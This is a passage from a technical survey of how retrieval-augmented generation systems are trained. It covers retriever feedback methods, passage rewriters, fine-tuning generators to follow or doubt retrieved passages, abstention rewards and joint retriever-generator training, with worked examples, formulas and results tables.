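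Giving the second passage credit doesn't fully solve the problem, because the retriever still has to find it from the question alone, and a passage about a wing's opening might not mention the architect. A system that searches again after reading the first passage can use the wing's name as its next query.

| Method | What the retriever learns from | Main cost of training | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
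| REPLUG LSR | Likelihood of the text that follows | About 32 million generator runs and repeated indexing | +0.4 to +0.8 points over the original retriever |
| Labels from a language model | The model's choice of useful passages | Labelling nearly 500,000 queries | Slightly worse than human labels on the training task |
| UAE | A small model of the generator's preferences | Training the reward model and then the retriever | +3.1 and +7.0 points of F1 |
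| R3 | Whether the answer is right | Less than a day on four graphics processors | +2.3 to +8.0 points |
| SCARLet | The effect of removing passages at random | Writing the training data and many generator runs per prompt | −2.2 to +5.4 points (BGE with Llama-3-8B) |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the retrievers, generators and tests differ. Xu and colleagues compare methods more directly. When SCARLet and REPLUG both started from Contriever, SCARLet did better in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and generator. But with Llama-3-8B as the generator, the newer retriever BGE, with no feedback training, beat the SCARLet-trained Contriever on eight of ten datasets. It therefore makes sense to try a newer retriever before training an old one on generator feedback.

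### Training a module between the two parts

A builder can also leave the retriever and the generator unchanged and train a module that processes the retrieved passages before they reach the generator. This avoids rebuilding the index, and it works even if an outside company runs the search engine. But the module can't use a passage that the retriever didn't return.

The simplest choice is to train a reranker. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* does this for questions about images. The generator answers each question using one candidate text at a time, and the text becomes a positive example if the answer is right and a negative example if it is wrong. As the reranker improves, new training pairs are chosen from its current ranking, which added as much as 2.58 percentage points over keeping the first set.

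These labels were unusually easy to produce because the answers were "yes", "no" or one of a few options. Having so few possible answers also makes the labels less reliable, because a generator guessing on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, and the program will then label a useless text positive. The collections also consisted of explanations that came with the datasets, so the results may not apply to ordinary web pages.

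BGM (Ke et al., 2024) goes further by training a language model to select and reorder the retrieved passages. According to the same work on image questions, this model learns first from artificially assembled sets of good passages, then through reinforcement learning on the quality of the final answer. Answer quality is closer to the system's goal than a relevance score is, but BGM adds another large model to the system.

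*Relevance to Utility* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents R2U, a method that rewrites the retrieved passages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model first rewrites the passages one at a time, using the others to clarify each one, then explains its reasoning and answers the question. The researchers keep only the rewritten passages and use them to train a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite all the retrieved passages at once. They then compare sets of rewritten passages and train the smaller model to prefer sets that lead to a right answer. Comparing whole sets matters because several partly informative passages can together produce a right answer.

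With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, average F1 on four question sets rose from 50.1 with the original passages to 58.9, while the best competing module reached 51.1. F1 rose most on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 52.0 to 67.3. Questions in that set require facts from several articles. On ordinary web questions, the score rose from 66.4% to 67.4% on a sample of 500, a difference of only five questions.

Much of the benefit seems to come from having a strong model write the examples. When a 70-billion-parameter model did the rewriting itself, prompts from an earlier summarising method did almost as well as R2U's on three of the four question sets. On the fourth and hardest, MuSiQue, R2U's prompts scored 37.1 and the earlier method's scored 24.7.

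Kim and colleagues present R2U as an approximation to an ideal rewriter with access to the correct answer. But their derivation uses whatever answer the large model produces, which may be wrong. A rewritten passage that led the model to a false date would count as a good example in the first stage. The second stage corrects some of these errors because it compares answers with a reference.

Rewriting also makes answers harder to check. The large model is instructed to use only the retrieved content, but a rewriter can still add something from memory. The generator's answer would then be faithful to a passage that no longer matches its source. Users of such a module should therefore check answers against the original documents.

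### Facts the generator already knows

The generator's feedback is a weak training signal for passages that confirm facts already stored in its parameters. Suppose the generator gives the museum's opening date a probability of 0.95 without any passage, 0.94 with passage A, 0.97 with B and 0.90 with C. Dividing each of the three probabilities with passages by their sum gives targets of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32. Training would raise the retriever's probability for B only to about 0.35, and it would raise C from 0.31 to 0.32, although C is about the wrong museum.

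R3 avoids learning from such flat targets by discarding any question for which all 100 passages lead to a right answer or all lead to a wrong one. The retriever then learns nothing from those questions, which is fine for accuracy with the current generator. But a user who wants a source for a well-known fact still needs the right passage, and so does a generator that has memorized fewer facts.

The feedback can also reward a passage that helps the generator recall an answer the passage doesn't contain. One question in the R3 experiments asks who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?". The retrieved passage describes the song's history without naming a singer, but the generator correctly named Bing Crosby. R3's rule would count this passage as a success, although a reader couldn't use it to verify the answer.

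This may partly explain why R3 made retrieval worse by the usual measure on TriviaQA. The share of questions whose top passage contained the answer fell from 56.1% to 53.9%, while answer accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.8%. Some of the new passages may be useful without containing the exact answer text, and others may only remind the generator of an answer it already knows. A builder can tell them apart by taking the questions that the generator answers correctly without retrieval and having people judge whether the passages support the answers. If support falls during training, adding some human relevance labels is a sensible remedy, since they train the retriever to find evidence whether or not the generator needs it.

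### Fitting to one generator

Because a passage's utility differs between models, a retriever trained on one generator's feedback may suit another less well. The PubHealth results show this happening during R3 training with Llama-3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent for three generators that used the same retriever:

| Share of training completed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
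|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7 | 66.7 | 49.8 |
| 25% | 67.7 | 67.1 | 50.4 |
| 50% | 68.8 | 67.0 | 48.2 |
| 75% | 69.4 | 66.1 | 47.7 |
| 100% | 69.5 | 65.2 | 46.7 |

The other generators gained a little in the first quarter of training, then lost more than they had gained. One of them was only a further-trained version of the same Llama model, so even updating the current generator could make the retriever worse than before.

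The problem depends on the task. On Natural Questions, the R3 retriever improved all three other generators tested by 2.2 to 3.6 points with one passage. The REPLUG retriever also helped eight GPT models, although only one had provided feedback. For short factual questions, different generators seem to benefit from fairly similar passages. The similarity is weaker when the generator has to judge a claim.

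A builder can detect this by running a second generator on the test questions throughout training. If the second generator's accuracy starts to fall while the first's is still rising, stopping early gives up some accuracy with the first generator but makes it easier to switch generators later.

### An outdated index

Until the program rebuilds the index, the retriever compares new question vectors with old passage vectors, and the generator gives feedback on passages that the current retriever might not have chosen. Accuracy that stalls between rebuilds and jumps after each one is a sign of this problem.

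REPLUG reduces the problem by regularly rebuilding the index. Other methods freeze the passage encoder and train only the question encoder, which keeps the index valid but prevents the retriever from learning to represent passages differently. UAE re-encodes a small set of candidates at each step and compares the question with those, so it doesn't need to search the whole collection during training.

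R3 uses a retriever whose question vectors have one number for each token in its vocabulary of about 30,000. The index records which tokens occur in each passage, so it stays valid when the encoder changes. R3 searches this fixed index, then encodes the top 20 passages with the latest parameters and reorders them. This clearly beat rebuilding an ordinary index three times in the experiments. But the researchers used a different retriever for the version with rebuilds, because the vocabulary-sized vectors didn't fit in their processors' memory, so some of the difference may come from the retriever.

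If training changes a dense retriever's passage encoder, the builder has to re-encode every passage before using the retriever, even if the index stayed fixed during training. If the collection changes daily, the builder also has to encode new documents with the new encoder. Otherwise the index will contain vectors from both versions of the encoder, and their scores won't be comparable.

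## Training the generator to rely on passages and to doubt them

A better retriever doesn't help if the generator ignores the right passage or relies on a wrong one. Builders who have the generator's weights can address this by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Most methods train the generator to rely more on its passages, but few train it to recognize when they may be wrong, although the tests with false and planted documents suggest that recent models need this at least as much.

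### Why ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the use of passages

Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on common instruction sets, including TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat, and tracked how far the models followed a context that contradicted their memory. This reliance on context rose early in training and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Fine-tuning should have made the models better at using a context, since some of the instructions come with a text to work from.

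They trace the fall to training examples whose answers the model already knows. The generator's loss pushes up the score of each right answer in proportion to one minus its probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 for a question about a private contract and 0.70 for one about a famous museum. The pushes are 0.90 and 0.30, so training mostly improves the answer to the contract question, which the model can only get by reading the passage. Later in training the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.90. The pushes are then 0.02 and 0.10, so the museum question has the larger remaining loss, and the model can lower it by relying more on what it remembers about the museum.

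Goyal and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Reliance on the context still fell when the training and test sets had no facts in common, so the models had not just memorised the test answers. It also fell when they trained the models only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include a text, though an example can include a text without needing it.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that fine-tuned models got worse at using the supplied context when the prompt was in chat format. They scored how much each training response depended on the context, and few examples in three instruction datasets scored highly. They added a special token to the high-scoring examples during training. Developers can then put the same token in a prompt to make the model pay more attention to the context.

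Later comparisons suggest that the decline may not be entirely harmful. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after instruction fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions were much less likely to accept a terse false statement, which the paper regards as the right response to an unsupported claim. Both versions followed a coherent false passage 88 to 100% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that models without instruction fine-tuning were generally at least as likely as fine-tuned ones to follow a contradicting context. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with its fine-tuned version agreeing with the context 18.1% more often.

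A test that uses only false contexts can't distinguish a model that has stopped using its context from one that has processed the context and rejected it. Some of the decline that Goyal and colleagues measured could therefore be useful scepticism. But scepticism gives little protection if it disappears when the false claim is presented in a fluent paragraph.

### Training on edited passages

If a passage contradicts the generator's memory and the training target is the passage's answer, the generator can't lower its loss by remembering. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, produced such examples automatically, using the name swaps familiar from conflict tests. They started with about 175,000 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and processed each in four steps:

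1. A program that recognises names, dates and numbers looks for the answer in the passage.
2. It draws a replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953 entries and rejects any whose length is very different.
3. It replaces every mention of the original and makes the replacement the new target answer.
4. It discards examples that fail simple checks, for instance because the replacement was already in the passage.

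This left 99,094 examples, or 57% of the starting questions. Most of the rejected questions had an answer that the program didn't recognise as a name, date or number. The set therefore contains almost no examples where the answer is an explanation or a yes or no.

An automatic check of 200 examples found no errors, but it tested only whether the swap had worked, and all 200 came from SQuAD. The swaps can leave obvious contradictions in the surrounding text. In one edited passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another published example, the question is which islands use the rufiyaa as their currency. The new target answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage as printed still gives the Maldives, so training on such an example would teach a generator to contradict its passage.

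Ju and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the set. They report that an AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision. The best evidence on the effects of such data comes from Goyal and colleagues, who found that training on question-answering examples with swapped names increased reliance on the context in other question-answering tasks, but not in other kinds of conflict.

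Training on swapped names may also remove resistance that the generator should keep. Recent models already follow most coherent false passages, and the claims they still resist tend to be terse or implausible. For example, this training teaches the generator to accept "Amritsar, Illinois", which should make a careful reader suspicious.

### Preferring the passage's answer

A builder can also train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one good and one bad. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. Its dataset, ConFiQA, is built from facts about well-known people, places and organisations. GPT-4 wrote a passage around each true fact, and a program then replaced part of the fact with something false.

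Some questions require combining up to four facts, such as who is the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the edited passages, Moore is American and the American president is Željko Komšić. The preferred response is a chain of reasoning from the passages to Komšić, and the rejected one is a chain from the real facts to Charles III.

For each pair, the loss is:

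$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the question with its edited passages, *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is a copy from before training, so the ratio ρ(*y*) is above 1 if training has made *y* more likely. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

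Suppose a passage says that the museum's wing opened in 2017, but the generator's own answer is 2014. Before training, it gives the 2017 response a probability of 0.30 and the 2014 response 0.60. Both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss with β at 0.1 falls to 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the 2017 response stays at 0.30 and the 2014 response drops to 0.15. The loss can therefore fall when the generator's own answer becomes less likely, even if the passage's answer becomes no more likely.

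In practice the models did move towards the passage. The table shows how often they gave the passage's false answer to single-fact questions in ConFiQA, in percent:

| Model | Before training | With a special prompt | After imitating faithful responses | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
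| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Training the models to imitate only the faithful responses had almost no effect. Bi and colleagues conclude that the model learns to use the passage from the comparison between faithful and bad responses. But Longpre and colleagues almost eliminated answers from memory in T5 by ordinary training on edited passages, so Bi and colleagues' imitation runs may have been too short or too gentle.

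The training also seems to suppress responses that give both the passage's answer and the true one. Such responses are useful because they can alert the user that the source looks wrong, as some of Qwen's did in the editing tests by Abbas and colleagues. On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, 60.7% of Llama 3's responses contained the passage's answer before DPO and 69.5% contained the true one, so at least 30% contained both. After DPO, only 8.5% contained the true answer, so at most 8.5% contained both.

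To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Scores changed by about a point on average, which shows that the models kept their knowledge. But the prompts contained no passages, so the test didn't measure whether the models would use that knowledge when a passage is wrong.

### Rewarding answers that depend on a passage

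Reinforcement learning lets the generator write its own answers and rewards the better ones. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer from memory earns as much as one from the passage. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards answers that become less likely without the supporting passage. It uses the leave-one-out method from the attribution tests as a training signal.

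For an answer *y* to question *q*, they define the evidential contribution as:

$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^{+}} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

*D* is the full set of passages, and *D*⁺ contains those that annotators have marked as supporting the answer. The minimum picks the supporting passage whose removal hurts most. The contrastive likelihood reward then discards small contributions and adjusts for the answer's length:

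$$R_{\text{CLR}}(y) = \begin{cases} E(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if } E(y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*T* is the number of tokens, and τ is a positive threshold. Without a length adjustment, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers until it reached the length limit. Dividing by *T* made learning much slower, so the researchers divided by its square root instead.

A high reward doesn't mean that an answer is true, so their hybrid version rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 across a group of answers to the same question, then multiplies it by 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Suppose passage B is the marked passage and gives 2017, the generator remembers 2014, and each answer has four tokens:

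| Answer | Likelihood with B | Likelihood without B | Contribution | Contrastive reward | Hybrid reward if 2017 is right | Hybrid reward if 2014 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| 2014 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contrastive reward always favours 2017, even if the passage is wrong. If 2014 is the right answer, the hybrid reward avoids this mistake but gives both answers zero. Training compares answers within a group, so the generator learns nothing from that question. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't handle false documents and may penalise a correct answer that contradicts one.

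They trained two Qwen3 models on questions that require several passages. On average over seven question sets, the hybrid reward beat the usual combination of rewards for correct answers and citations by 0.7 to 1.9 points. On PRGB, a test designed to separate reading from memory, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.6% with either the contrastive reward or a plain correctness reward when it answered without writing out its reasoning. This contradicts their claim of an advantage of more than three points in every comparison on that test.

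The comparison of accuracy with and without documents is more convincing. The final model scored 83.8% with them and 27.9% without, a difference of 55.9 points, compared with 42.9 points for an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy without documents barely changed during training, so the model had learned to use documents better without losing much of what it knew.

The reward also goes to tokens that depend trivially on a passage. In an example the researchers analyse, document numbers in the answer scored highly. Removing document 2 makes the generator much less likely to write "2", but writing the number doesn't show that it used the document's content. Builders who use this reward should therefore check that it hasn't merely taught the generator to mention its documents more often.

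### Detecting a conflict inside the model

The methods described so far change the generator's behaviour without identifying when a conflict occurs. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, to detect statements that contradict the generator's memory. The probe is trained on MQuAKE, a collection of facts before and after an edit. For Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 97% on held-out MQuAKE statements and 82 to 88% on three other datasets, so it generalises reasonably well.

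The full method, ProbeRAG, has three stages. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into single statements, and an encoder keeps those most similar to the question. The probe then marks the statements that conflict with the generator's memory. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the generator with an extra loss that directs its attention to the marked statements:

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P} (1 - \alpha_{ij})$$

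*L*_gen is the ordinary next-token loss, and α_ij is the attention from token *i* to token *j*. The set *P* pairs each token *j* in a marked statement with itself and every token after it. Accuracy was highest with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Higher values increased attention to the marked statements but made the answers worse, probably because the generator attended too little to the question and the rest of the context.

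On the ConFiQA questions with several false facts, Llama 3.1's F1 score against the passage's answer rose from 28.0 to 89.2, compared with 76.9 under Context-DPO. The comparison is less fair on Qwen3-8B, where Context-DPO changed no score by more than 0.3 points, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of Context-DPO itself.

ProbeRAG still scored an F1 of 81.4 without the probe, so the probe accounts for only about 8 of the 61 points gained. The probe mattered more on FaithEval, a test whose conflicts differ from those in the training data. The full method scored 74.4 there, but without the probe it scored 61.7, below the untrained model's 66.9.

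The probe detects when a passage conflicts with the generator's memory, but not which of them is right. ProbeRAG always responds by strengthening the passage's influence, and the benchmarks count this as correct. When the collection is unreliable, it seems better to use the signal to trigger a second search, compare sources or warn the user.

### Ignoring distractors and abstaining

A generator also has to learn to recognise irrelevant passages. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose results Jeripity Venkata summarises, found that in more than 60% of cases, adding a context stopped six models from using an answer they had learned, whether or not the context was relevant. Training only on prompts where every passage is useful can't correct this.

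One solution is to mix distractors into the training prompts. According to Ju and colleagues, KAFT combines irrelevant passages with passages whose facts have been swapped, so that the generator practises both following passages and ignoring them. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a more recent example for questions that require several documents. Each prompt contains the supporting documents and some distractors. The generator writes a plan, lists the documents it intends to use, reasons from them and gives an answer.

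CRAFT gives the generator four rewards, including one for following the format and one for a correct answer. The citation reward is 1 if the generator lists exactly the supporting documents, 0.5 if it lists only some of them or adds others, and 0 if it lists none of them. For the fourth reward, a larger language model checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents, leads to the answer and makes only supported claims. A generator can always get at least 0.5 for citation by listing every document. A reward based on the share of listed documents that are correct would discourage this better.

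To teach abstention, a builder can take an answerable question, remove the supporting passages, keep the distractors and set the target to a statement that the documents don't contain the answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to make abstaining worthwhile too. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, then answering with a probability *p* of being right pays off on average only if

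$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The generator should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if *c* is 1, and more than 80% likely if *c* is 4. The correctness rewards in CTRL-RAG and CRAFT give zero to both wrong answers and abstentions, which is the same as setting *c* to 0. Under those rewards alone, guessing instead of abstaining can raise the generator's reward but never lower it.

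Too much training in abstaining makes a generator abstain even when a passage contains the answer. It could learn that an imperfect match between question and passage means "no answer", and then reject passage B in the museum example because most of it is about the architect. Builders can reduce this risk by pairing each unanswerable prompt with an answerable one that has the same question and distractors, so that the two differ only in whether the supporting passage is present.

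### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

Liu and colleagues designed CRAFT partly to find out whether training for faithfulness makes answers less accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from three question sets and measured exact-match accuracy. Their faithfulness score is the share of responses that the judging model found consistent and supported. The table gives both in percent, with accuracy first:

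| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Imitating example responses | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Accuracy and faithfulness rose together on all three sets. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, correct citations and the right format. Adding the judge's reward raised accuracy by only 1.6 to 1.8 points and faithfulness by only 1.5 to 2.1 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, got worse at answering and remained close to zero.

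The same model judged the responses in training and in the final test, so the generator could have learned to exploit that judge's biases. Liu and colleagues had two people check 500 responses on MuSiQue, and the model's judgments matched theirs 93% of the time. This makes a large error unlikely, at least on that set.

Their answer to the question in the title is therefore no, but only for true documents. The supporting documents in these tests always led to the reference answer, so following them closely was unlikely to make a correct answer wrong. The tests provide little evidence about collections with outdated or planted documents.

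Other abilities can also suffer. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained part of the drop, but it was still considerable among answers of similar length. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained with supporting texts stored and used less knowledge of their own. Such a generator has less knowledge to fall back on when retrieval fails and less to check a false passage against.

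### Following true passages without following false ones

Bi and colleagues count a model's false answers on ConFiQA as successes because the passages support them. But a model that repeats false passages more often is also easier to deceive with planted documents. Llama 3 repeated the passage's false statement 35.8% of the time before DPO and 69.7% afterwards. If an attacker's document reached the prompt 60% of the time, the attack would succeed 21% of the time before DPO and 42% afterwards.

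Whether the training helps overall depends on how often the passage is right in a conflict. Suppose either the passage or the generator's memory is right, the passage is right in a share *r* of conflicts, and the generator follows it in a share *f*, regardless of whether it is true. The share of conflicts that the generator gets right is then:

$$A = f r + (1-f)(1-r)$$

When Llama 3 chose one side, it followed the passage 45% of the time before DPO and 85% afterwards. DPO therefore raises *A* from 0.49 to 0.59 if the passage is right in 63% of conflicts, but lowers it from 0.51 to 0.42 if the passage is right in only 39%. These values of *A* assume that the model follows true passages at the same rate as false ones, which Bi and colleagues didn't test.

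Training helps with both kinds of collection only if it makes the generator follow true passages more often than false ones. None of these training studies reports both rates for the same trained model. Bi and colleagues tested mainly false passages, and Liu and colleagues tested true ones. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* scores the generator on following the passage, so its scores don't show whether the generator learned to doubt a passage.

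*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that constant reliance on context isn't enough when passages vary in quality, and proposes a continuous control over how strongly the model relies on them. A developer could set it high for a firm's approved manuals and low for the open web. An adjustable setting is better than a level of trust fixed in training, but a single setting for a whole collection doesn't separate its good documents from its bad ones.

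The generator can learn when to rely on a passage and when to doubt it only if something in the prompt correlates with whether the passage is true, such as a publication date, a named source, agreement with independent passages or a conflict with a fact it has learned well. If two training passages look equally reliable but one is false, training the generator to use the true one and reject the false one teaches it to guess or to memorise the examples.

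### Mixing the training data

A builder can start by running the generator on each candidate question several times without passages. The questions it consistently gets right shouldn't dominate the examples that have a true passage, because such questions weakened reliance on the context in experiments by Goyal and colleagues. They are useful for testing whether the generator resists a misleading passage, since that test needs a fact the generator already knows.

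| What the prompt contains | Target response | What the generator practises |
|---|---|---|
| A true passage with an answer it didn't know | The passage's answer | Reading |
| A true passage among distractors | The passage's answer, citing only that passage | Selecting |
| Distractors only | An abstention, or the remembered answer if the product allows it | Ignoring |
| A false passage and an instruction to use only the documents | The passage's answer, attributed to the document | Following an explicit rule |
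| A false passage next to a more reliable source | The reliable source's answer, with a note on the conflict | Doubting |
| No passage | An ordinary good response | Keeping its knowledge and general skills |

The explicit instruction in the fourth row lets the generator learn from edited passages without learning that passages are always true. The special token of Wang and colleagues works in a similar way, marking when to concentrate on the context. Sun and colleagues warn that increasing reliance on context can help one task and harm another, so the prompt should make clear which task the generator is doing.

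These studies don't establish the best proportions of training examples. A reasonable starting point is to match the proportions in the real system, using a sample of its questions to estimate how often the retriever returns only distractors and how often a passage is out of date. Rare but dangerous cases, such as planted documents, need to be overrepresented, or the generator will get very little training on them.

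### Tests to run together

The builder should run the same tests before and after training, with the same prompts and the same questions, none of which appear in the training data:

| Test | What to count | Fault that training may have introduced |
|---|---|---|
| True passages that contradict a wrong memory | Corrected answers | Stubbornness |
| False passages that contradict a right memory | False answers | Credulity |
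| The right passage with hard distractors | Correct answers | Poor selection |
| Distractors only | Unsupported answers | Guessing |
| Answerable questions with a good passage | Abstentions | Excessive caution |
| Questions and instructions without passages | Correct and useful responses | Lost knowledge or skills |

The first two rows have to appear side by side. Suppose a generator follows 60% of true passages and 40% of false ones before training, and 90% and 85% after. The first test improves by 30 points. But if half of the conflicts involve a false passage, and the generator answers correctly from memory whenever it rejects one, its accuracy in conflicts falls from 60% to 52.5%. With 400 questions per test, the margin of error on each rate is about five points, which is small enough to detect a change of this size.

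The false passages should include coherent, newly written ones as well as passages with swapped names, because models respond to the two very differently. At least one test should also use a kind of task absent from the training data, such as summarising instead of answering a question, because reliance on passages can improve in question answering alone and the other tests wouldn't show this. If a language model supplied rewards during training, a different model or a person should mark the final answers.

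## Training the retriever and the generator together

The methods described so far train either the retriever or the generator while the other stays fixed. Joint training updates both using a shared measure of answer quality, usually the likelihood of the correct answer. It requires questions and answers but no labels for relevant passages. Joint training is difficult because each model has to learn from the other while the other is still inaccurate.

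### Summing over the passages

For their 2020 system, Lewis and colleagues had a question *x* and an answer *y* for each training example, but no record of which passage *z* the answer should come from. They treated the passage as a hidden variable, meaning something that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. The standard way to handle a hidden variable is to sum over its possible values:

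$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's softmax share for a passage, and the second is the likelihood of the answer when the generator reads only that passage. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum. The sum is 0.215 for the museum numbers, which are repeated in the table below.

To see what the retriever learns, write *p*_d for a passage's share, ℓ_d for its answer likelihood and *P* for the total. Raising the score *s*_d increases that passage's own share at a rate of *p*_d(1 − *p*_d) and reduces the share of every other passage *j* at a rate of *p*_d*p*_j. Adding up the effects on the total gives

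$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_d} = p_d\,\ell_d - p_d \sum_j p_j\,\ell_j = p_d(\ell_d - P)$$

and dividing by *P* gives the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial s_d} = \frac{p_d\,\ell_d}{P} - p_d$$

A passage's score therefore rises if the passage makes the answer more likely than the weighted average of all the passages does. The fraction *p*_dℓ_d/*P* is the passage's posterior share, which is the model's probability that the passage is the source, given the answer.

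| Passage | Retriever's share | Answer likelihood | Posterior share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.51 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.24 |

The KL loss used to train a retriever on generator feedback pushed passage B up by 0.66 because its target ignored the retriever's current ranking. In joint training, the target includes each passage's current share, which slows the correction of a bad ranking. If A, B and C had shares of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, the average likelihood weighted by share would be 0.088, and training would raise B by 0.08 and A by 0.09. A would rise even though it has no date, because its likelihood of 0.10 is slightly above that average.

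The same posterior shares weight the generator's update. In the original example, 69% of the weight goes to writing the date with passage B in the prompt, and 24% goes to writing it from memory with passage A in the prompt.

Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that sums over passages separately for each token:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

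The token version helps when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose one passage gives the month of the opening and another gives the year, each with a share of 0.5, and the generator gives a token a probability of 0.9 if the passage contains it and 0.1 if not. The full answer then has a probability of 0.09 under the first formula and 0.25 under the second, which is the token version. The token version did better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts, but made little difference on short factual questions.

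On development questions from Natural Questions, the first version scored 41.2% with a frozen retriever and 44.0% with a trained one. The frozen retriever had already learned from labelled passages for those questions, so the 2.8-point gain came on top of ordinary retriever training. On the fact-checking set FEVER, however, BM25 with no training beat the trained retriever by 0.6 points.

### When the right passage is missing

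The sum covers only the passages that the retriever returned. If the system retrieves only the top two for the museum question, it gets A and C, with shares of 0.62 and 0.38. The total falls to 0.081, and the gradient is +0.14 for A and −0.14 for C. B's gradient is zero because the formula doesn't contain its score. Training then raises the score of A, which doesn't contain the date.

B's score may still change by accident, because Lewis and colleagues updated the question encoder, which changes the question vector's dot product with every stored passage. But nothing in this example steers the vector towards B. Retrieving more passages in training makes a miss less likely, but each extra passage requires another generator run.

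The generator can also be too weak to give the retriever a useful signal. Early in training, it might not yet use its passages well and might give the right date a probability of 0.10 with passage A, 0.12 with B and 0.09 with C. The push on B would then be 0.04 instead of 0.51. The retriever would keep returning poor passages, and the generator would rarely train on good ones.

In early experiments on story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that the retriever learned to return the same documents whatever the input. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than the generator alone. They suggest this may have happened because stories need fewer specific facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a less informative gradient. A developer can detect this failure by counting how many different passages the retriever returns across a set of unrelated questions.

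### A guide that knows the answer

Such problems are worse when many answers are acceptable. If a visitor says "tell me about the new wing", a good reply could mention its architect, its cost or its opening date. The training data might contain only the reply about the date, so only the passage with the date helps to predict that reply.

*Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) argues that joint training gives the generator two conflicting jobs. It has to provide the retriever's training signal by giving the recorded reply a much higher likelihood with the right passage than with the others. It also has to learn to write that reply from whatever relevant passage it receives. As it gets better at the second job, the likelihoods differ less and the retriever can learn less from them. But if only the right passage makes the reply likely, the generator gets little practice at using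 the other relevant passages.

Their solution is a second retriever, used only in training, that searches with both the question and the recorded answer. This guide can find the passage with the date even if the ordinary retriever missed it. Training maximises

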